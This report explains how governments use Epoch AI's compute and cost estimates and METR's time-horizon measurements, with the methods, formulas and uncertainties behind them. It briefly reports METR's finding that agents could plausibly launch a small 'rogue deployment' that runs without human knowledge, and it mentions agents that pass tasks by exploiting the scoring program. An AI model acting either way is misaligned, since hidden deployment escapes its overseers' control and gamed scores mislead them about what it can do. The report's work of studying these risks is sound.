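# How governments use Epoch AI's and METR's data on AI progress

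## What do Epoch AI and METR publish, and what counts as an official document?

Epoch AI and METR are non-profit research groups that measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Epoch AI mostly tracks what goes into AI models, such as computing power and money, while METR mostly tests what the resulting systems can do. Government departments, legislatures and international bodies quote both groups when they describe how fast AI is moving, and some officials base their expectations for the coming years on the groups' figures.

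Developers train a model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers count it in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. (FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.) Large training runs take about 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) FLOP or more.

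A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so models drop out of the category as better ones appear. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

### Epoch AI

Epoch AI now gives 2021 as its founding year, but in its report on 2022, when it was called Epoch, it gave April 2022. The work probably began on the earlier date and the organisation on the later one. It had 13 staff at the time, and another charity, Rethink Priorities, hosted it legally and financially. In early 2025 it became an independent non-profit with its own board, and Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff in its review of 2025.

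Epoch AI's main products are public databases. The best known covers more than 3,200 AI systems going back to 1950, with fields for training compute, cost and hardware. Others cover chip sales, company revenues and data centres, which Epoch's researchers follow through satellite images and permits. Anyone may reuse the data for free. Since October 2025 the group has also published the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on at least four benchmarks into a single score. Writing in *The Epoch Brief* in November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

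In its best-known trend, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval (the range in which the true rate plausibly lies) of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI had to estimate this figure, as it does for most frontier models.

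"According to Epoch" can refer to several kinds of publication. In 2025 Epoch published 14 reports and papers, 38 "Data Insights" (short analyses, each built around one chart) and 40 issues of a newsletter in which individual authors comment and sometimes speculate. An official who cites the newsletter is citing one person's argument, which should be weighed differently from a database that outsiders can download and check.

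Most of Epoch AI's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and those from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, roughly 95% of the value of all gifts listed with an amount. Nearly half of Coefficient Giving's total came in a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch AI's data. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, told Epoch AI that the funder often took numbers from Epoch AI's reports for its own work on AI timelines.

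Epoch also sells research to clients including the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the European Union's AI Office, and companies whose models it measures. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Google DeepMind commissioned a report that projects AI trends to 2030. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* defends the FrontierMath commission by arguing that a hard mathematics test would show the public how well AI handles novel reasoning. The group discloses these contracts, as well as its holdings of some semiconductor and AI shares, and says it cares about editorial independence over anything it publishes from the contracts.

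Epoch AI does not lobby or make policy recommendations, though the difference between analysis and recommendation can be small. Its own example is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. Epoch might estimate how many developers a given threshold would cover, and might add that lawmakers who want to keep that number small will have to raise the threshold, but it would not tell them whether to keep the number small.

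### METR

METR, pronounced "meter", stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. According to Longterm Wiki, Beth Barnes founded it in 2022. It began as ARC Evals, inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and is now a standalone organisation according to EA Forum's *METR* page. METR says it studies leading AI agents to find out whether the companies that build them are heading towards a loss of control.

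Governments mostly know METR for one chart, which shows the *time horizon* of successive AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes to do it, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

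The hours on the chart are the time people take to complete the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures, warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work alone for two hours; when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

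For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR's researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

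METR publishes the analysis code and raw data behind its time horizons, so readers can check them more fully than its company assessments, which depend on what the company will release. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed that fact, which it had kept the right to do.

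Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other donors include foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to give technical help to the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it large amounts of free model use, which it needs for testing.

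Epoch AI and METR have close ties. METR funded Epoch's work on a benchmark of long software projects, and their joint benchmark, MirrorCode, tests whether agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Ajeya Cotra sat on Epoch's board as of January 2026 and appears on METR's list of technical staff. Epoch's compute figures and METR's time horizons still measure different things by different methods, so an error in one would not carry over to the other. But a government that hears the same outlook from both groups should probably not count it as two independent opinions, because they belong to the same research community.

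### Doubling times and yearly growth

METR usually states its trend as a *doubling time*, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double, while Epoch often states growth per year. A quantity with a doubling time of T months doubles 12/T times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) annually. Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles log2(g) times in that year, so its doubling time is 12/log2(g) months.

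| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | A quantity that has grown at about this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 16 times | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times | Time horizon, since 2019; total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 |
| 5.2 months | 5 times | 125 times | Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 |
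| 4.3 months | 6.9 times | 330 times | Time horizon in recent years, on a faster estimate |

Epoch's figures on AI chips are easy to confuse. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures the whole stock of AI computing power, while *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measures only what chip makers add to that stock each quarter. Seven months is also METR's long-run doubling time for time horizons, so a speaker who tells a committee that "AI is doubling every seven months" could mean either of two unrelated trends.

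*Extrapolation* means extending a trend beyond the dates or values that researchers have measured. When officials extrapolate, small differences in the yearly rate become large ones. Epoch's interval for growth in training compute, fourfold to sixfold a year, becomes 64-fold to 216-fold over three years. For time horizons, the choice of starting date matters even more. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. Over three years, those rates give 27-fold and 1,000-fold growth.

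### Official documents and their standing

Figures from Epoch and METR turn up in documents with very different authority. The table sorts them by who stands behind the content.

| Kind of document | Who stands behind it | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The legislature, or a body with powers from it | Binding duties |
| National strategy | The government of the day | Aims and spending plans, which a successor can drop |
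| Government analysis | A department or agency, sometimes only its staff | Evidence for ministers, who may ignore it |
| Synthesis report | Independent experts with government backing | A summary of existing research, with few or no new tests |
| Working paper of an international body | The authors | Material for discussion among member countries |
| Testimony at a hearing | The witness | An entry in the legislature's record |

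Laws are the rarest of these and the most consequential. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for instance, set a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so an estimate of a model's training compute can affect its developer's legal obligations.

Two British bodies produce much of the government analysis. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises the prime minister and cabinet on scientific evidence and writes scenarios of how AI might develop. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models itself. AISI donates to METR, and since January 2026 METR has run its time-horizon tests on Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

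Some analysis published by government bodies does not represent their official position. Epoch AI lists a US Federal Reserve note on AI competition among the citations of its work in 2025. The note appeared in FEDS Notes, a series that presents the views of the central bank's staff rather than the position of its board. Epoch also briefed members of the US Congress, congressional staff and the UK government's AI directorate that year. Such briefings leave little public record, so a count of citations will understate how much officials rely on the data.

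The leading synthesis report is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the content, made no specific policy recommendations, and state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The report still looks like a government publication because British and Indian ministers wrote forewords, AISI staff served in its secretariat, and the copyright belongs to the Crown.

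Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Tom Davidson, a member of Epoch's board, also belonged to the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report*. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Philip Fox, one of the report's core writers, calls METR's chart a key reference for the report. Reviewers from dozens of countries then read the drafts, which is a check on how the writers present a number but not a second measurement. A time horizon in the report is still METR's, with the same tasks and error bars.

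The United Nations has a similar, newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which has 40 members. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance, and plans to publish its first full report in 2027.

Working papers come mainly from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries that collects statistics and compares policies. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the rest of the decade. Bengio and colleagues used OECD research for the scenarios in their own report, so an idea can appear in two official-looking documents without any government having endorsed it.

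Several of the documents that use the data most state explicitly that they are not policy. GO-Science states that its AI scenarios are not government policy. The UN panel does not speak for the UN. Its members serve "in their personal capacity", independent of any government, company or institution, according to the United Nations (2026) announcement. The OECD paper gives its authors' analysis, not the official view of the OECD or its member countries. A headline such as "the UN warns" or "the OECD expects" therefore credits an institution with a judgement made by a few dozen experts or, in the OECD's case, by six authors.

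## How does Epoch AI estimate the compute and cost of training a model?

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI copies the figure into its database. Developers of frontier models rarely publish it, so Epoch's researchers have to estimate it. They can count the arithmetic operations that the model's design and training data require, or work out how many the developer's chips performed during training. According to *Estimation*, Epoch's guide to these methods, it prefers the first when it has enough information, because the second usually requires guessing how efficiently the chips worked.

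### Counting the operations

Training adjusts a model's *parameters*, the internal numbers that determine its output. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer multiplies by roughly every parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, so one pass through the model takes about two operations per parameter. During training the computer also has to work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. That makes six:

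Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data more than once, Epoch counts the tokens each time. The formula suits *dense* models, which use all their parameters on every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and Epoch counts only those.

One of Epoch's worked examples is the Transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models are based on. It had 213 million parameters, and its developers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. The formula gives 6 × (2.13 × 10^8) × (7.5 × 10^9), which is about 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch instead counts the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that turn words into numbers, which the computer looks up rather than multiplies by. Without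 these parameters, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18.

### Working back from the chips

The hardware estimate needs no knowledge of the model's design:

Training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the chip's specifications. *Utilisation* is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other.

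Epoch's example is Image GPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI disclosed that the largest version took about 2,500 "V100-days" to train, equivalent to 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips working for one day. A V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilisation, the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

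OpenAI supplied only the chip-days. Epoch assumed the utilisation, and its estimate would be two-thirds higher at 50%. Epoch also assumed the number format, which is how many bits the computer uses to store each number. Chips run faster with fewer bits, and the format can matter more than utilisation. The developers of MedBERT, a model trained on medical data, reported using one V100 chip for a week but didn't report the format, so estimates of the compute could differ fourfold.

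Epoch does not adjust its FLOP totals for number format, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Two training runs with the same total can therefore need quite different numbers of chips.

### When a developer discloses nothing

For GPT-4, Epoch relied on second-hand reports that allowed a rough estimate of the hardware and the training time. When even that is missing, its researchers can infer compute from how well a model performs:

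1. They collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute they already know.
2. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute.
3. They find the point on each curve that matches the undisclosed model's score and read off the compute.
4. They check the curves by holding back some of the scores, and combine the result with anything they know about the developer's computing resources.

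A developer with better training methods can reach the same score with less compute, so this procedure will overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient model. Epoch tries to limit the error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But Epoch has to judge a model's efficiency without seeing how it was trained. Epoch also tells users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, because the estimates are themselves based on those scores.

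Image and video generators have few standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI looked at which outputs users preferred and at each developer's computing resources to find models that might have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It identified 33 models of all kinds at or above that level.

Each database entry carries a confidence grade. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades have stood for 90% confidence intervals.

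| Grade | Accurate within a factor of | Typical basis | Range for an estimate of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reports the compute, or everything except utilisation | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 | An important detail, such as number format, is missing | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | about 30 | Plausible ranges for hardware and training time, as with GPT-4 | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 |

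These ranges are wide enough that a model with a "Likely" estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could be above or below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch bases the grade on the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and amount of training data), so the compute figure is sometimes more certain than its grade suggests. Epoch's charts mark speculative entries with a question mark, but the mark is lost when someone copies the number into a report.

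### Which models enter the trend

The trends Epoch AI finds depend on which models it includes. It calls a model *notable* if it advanced the state of the art on a recognised benchmark, has more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, or was widely used (for example, by more than a million people a month). Epoch also includes models that cost over $1 million to develop. The list is incomplete, and many entries have no compute estimate.

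Epoch classifies a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out. A very capable model that took unusually little compute to train could therefore fall outside the category.

To find a growth rate, Epoch AI plots the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises by 0.7 a year, compute grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, a year. In May 2024, Epoch did this for several groups of models and found several different growth rates.

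| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 times | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Frontier models (top ten) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Frontier models (top ten) | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
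| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The rate for all notable language models is so high because these models started small. They caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds around 2020, about when OpenAI released GPT-3, and then grew at roughly the same pace as the rest.

The estimated growth rate for frontier models fell from 5.3 to 4.2 when Epoch allowed the trend line to bend. The researchers fitted lines with a bend at various dates, kept the one that fit best, and repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the data. A bent line fit better than a straight one every time, with growth slowing around 2018. Epoch tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so they could grow quickly until developers needed large dedicated clusters.

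Epoch's figure of 4.2 times a year excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from DeepMind that used far more compute than other models of their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them lowers the growth rate after the bend to 3.3 times a year.

Epoch AI recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary of recent growth in training compute, and said the evidence for language models was also consistent with growth of up to sevenfold a year. The number of top models counted matters less than the choices above. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the growth of the top five, ten and fifteen models.

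Epoch also checked whether the rate would have predicted later models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of four to five times a year gives 1–3 × 10^25 by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. This is a weak test, because GPT-4 was among the models used to find the rate. Someone with only the data up to mid-2020 would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Those rates give a range of about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 for March 2023. The true value probably lies in that range, but the top is more than eight times the bottom.

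The November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a growth rate of 5x per year for the compute used to train the top five language models, which has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Epoch's 2024 figure of "4-5x" covered a broader group of models, so the change to "5x" is not evidence that growth has sped up. For top language models, Epoch had already found growth of 5.0x per year in 2024.

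Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If that trend continued, developers would reach that limit around 2027. They would then have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

### What training costs

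*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of training costs. It calculates costs in three ways, which together cover hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff. Its main series uses *amortised* costs, which include only the part of the chips' value that a training run uses up, because the developer can use the chips again afterwards.

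On this measure, the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. For models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, AI chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. Other server parts made up 15–22% of the cost, the network connecting the chips 9–13%, and energy 2–6%. If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

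The series covers 45 frontier models, and its inputs are no more reliable than those used for the compute estimates. According to a copy of Epoch's cost page on Longterm Wiki, the researchers took the type and number of chips and the length of each training run from developers' disclosures or credible third-party reports.

Epoch's November 2026 dashboard gives a faster rate, with training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other current figures. If compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar of chips buys 49% more performance each year, as Epoch estimates for the period since 2023, costs should grow by 5/1.49, or about 3.4-fold. Over three years, 2.4-fold annual growth multiplies costs by 14 and 3.5-fold growth by 43, so cost projections depend heavily on which rate is used. The rates probably differ at least partly because they cover different models and years. The 2024 study starts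 in 2016 and includes AlphaGo, whereas the other training trends on the dashboard start in 2020 and cover language models.

Compute can also be turned into money directly. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide a model's FLOP by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly price of a chip:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

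They use the Nvidia H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. For the main part of training, they assume utilisation of 15–35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million at $2 per chip-hour. The same run would cost about $120 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, or about $560 million at 15% and $3.00. The cost is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than four, even when the FLOP figure is exact.

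### The final run and the rest of research

These figures cover only the final training run of one model. Before that run, a company tries out ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

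That estimate covered one company in one year. Denain and Wu could check the pattern when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Both companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs with the formula above. They matched each period of spending with the models released a quarter later.

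| Company | R&D compute spending | Period of spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | Late 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu estimated at between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the company's total still includes research on them. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so the safest conclusion is that final training runs take a minority of R&D compute spending.

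The percentages are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between experiments and while researchers fix failed jobs. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending.

The distinction matters to a government that wants to know what it would take to build a frontier model. The cost of the final run is closer to what a competitor would pay if it already knew which methods worked, whereas the first company to build such a model also had to pay to find those methods.

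Total company spending is even larger because it includes the computers that serve customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists Josh You's estimate of almost $10 billion for Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

### Testing the estimates against a developer's own statement

Outsiders can seldom compare these estimates with the true values. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made a partial comparison possible by publishing *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which released internal data on how the company trains its Claude models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records.

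The limit includes *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. backslashN (2026) relayed this clarification on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*. The limit would mean much less if it left out that stage. The same post quotes Anthropic's statement that "in many cases they used considerably less".

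In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who independently makes similar estimates, revised an earlier guess that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 8-bit arithmetic. The new guess involves about a quarter as many FLOP but about half as many chips, because it assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which runs more slowly. Nesov also pointed out that saying "most" Claude models leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

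It is harder to tell whether Epoch's own entries for these models were too high. Epoch lists no run larger than Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so any figure it gives for a Claude model should be no higher than that. An entry of 5 × 10^26 for a model that took 10^26 would be five times too high, which is outside the range for a "Confident" grade but within that for a "Likely" one. The same entry would be further off for the models that took "considerably less". Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its models, not a figure for each, so Epoch cannot use the statement to correct individual entries. Epoch does not appear to have replied publicly in the first days after the article.

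Errors in one direction distort a trend more than large random ones, which partly cancel out across many models. Estimates based on benchmarks could plausibly be too high because they count gains from better algorithms as gains from more compute, and Kaplan attributes the low compute figures to rapid progress in algorithms. Anthropic's figures, as reported by Radar Digital, show that scores can change independently of the scale of early training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. The later stages also use compute, so these figures do not prove that the three models used the same total amount.

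If public estimates had always been too high by the same factor, the growth rate would still be right. If they had drifted steadily from accurate in 2020 to three times too high in 2026, measured growth of fivefold a year would mean real growth of about 4.2-fold, near the bottom of Epoch's confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The actual effect could be smaller, because Epoch's trend uses only the five largest language models at any time, and the Claude models that took less than 10^26 FLOP may not be among them.

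Anthropic's final training runs could be small even though its spending is rising rapidly. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost between 0.3% and 1.4% of the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute by late 2026.

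## How does METR measure a time horizon?

METR gives an AI agent tasks that people have already been timed doing. If the agent passes most ten-minute tasks and fails most ten-hour ones, its time horizon is somewhere in between, and METR estimates it by fitting a statistical curve to the results.

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks but kept the same basic steps.

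### Tasks and human times

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Time a person takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a language model with scrambled word tables |

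METR wrote the SWAA tasks to extend the trend back to 2019. GPT-3 failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task, so METR needed easier tasks to measure its horizon.

Each HCAST task comes with written instructions, any files it needs and a program that scores the result. METR designs the tasks so that a skilled person can do them without knowing a particular company or its code.

To time the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, METR contracted professionals who had about five years of relevant experience on average and worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks, using a web application that could accurately measure times of a few seconds. Altogether, people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR's researchers estimated the human time for each of the 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable measurement.

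METR sets a task's length at the *geometric mean* of the times of successful attempts, which is the nth root of the n times multiplied together. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times tend to vary by multiples and because it predicts AI performance better.

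In RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could on each task, so METR counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long. An agent passes a task if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on it.

### From attempts to a horizon

METR connects the model to a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools such as a command line and returns the results of its actions. Staff adjust this setup on a small, separate set of tasks. The resulting agent then attempts each task in the main suite several times (eight in the 2025 paper, six in the procedure METR now describes on its website). Afterwards, reviewers check whether the agent passed any task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks per model.

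METR then fits a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success probability of 1/2. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) writes the same curve as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). METR calculates the values of h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. Because an agent tends to pass or fail similar tasks together, METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so nine variants of one puzzle count as three tasks.

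Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

Horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent passes two-thirds of its attempts at one-hour tasks and one-third of its attempts at four-hour tasks. Under the formula, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. The odds are 2 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 2 at four hours, so h^β = 2 and (h/4)^β = 1/2. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 4^β = 4, so β = 1 and h = 2. The agent's 50% horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon is 2 × (1/0.8 − 1) = 0.5 hours.

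A flatter curve would widen the gap. If β were 0.5 and the 50% horizon were still two hours, the 80% horizon would be 2 × 0.25² hours, or seven and a half minutes. For the models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off one curve with two adjustable values. An agent that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon, as one of the paper's main authors explained in a later note for METR. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

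The 50% figure also averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for agents. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend from 2019 to 2025

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 12 frontier models. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these horizons, as Epoch does for training compute, and calculated the seven-month doubling time from its slope (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizons were shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

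The researchers compared this exponential trend with a linear one, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic one, in which the horizon grows ever faster and reaches infinity on a particular date. The linear and hyperbolic trends fitted the data poorly, while the exponential trend explained at least 96% of the variation.

METR's researchers decided against more flexible curves because 12 data points were too few to support them. They also couldn't rule out growth that eventually levels off, since the early part of such a curve looks exponential. A curve can therefore fit past progress well and still be wrong about future progress. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's newer data, presents four models of progress that fit about equally well but make very different predictions.

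In 2025 there were already signs of faster growth. Horizons doubled every 172 days when the researchers used only models from 2023 onwards and left out the SWAA tasks, but that was within the margin of error. Using only models from 2024 onwards made the trend steeper still, but that left just seven frontier models.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or an agent could cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31.

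METR measured 14 models again on the new suite and compared the trends.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models since 2023. The estimate fell from 165 days because METR changed its task suite in January 2026, so the drop doesn't mean that AI progress sped up then. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones.

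The new suite has 31 long tasks, but METR had human times for only five of them. The lengths of the others are estimates. The original suite had 14 long tasks, six of which had human times.

### How uncertain is a single measurement?

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, using its original task suite. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper bound was more than 11 times the lower.

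METR calculates such intervals by *bootstrapping*. A program draws a random selection from the existing task families, tasks and attempts, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates forms the interval. The interval for Opus 4.5 extended so far upwards because the suite had few tasks long enough to show where the model would start to fail. If a random selection left out some of the hard ones, few failures remained to limit the estimate.

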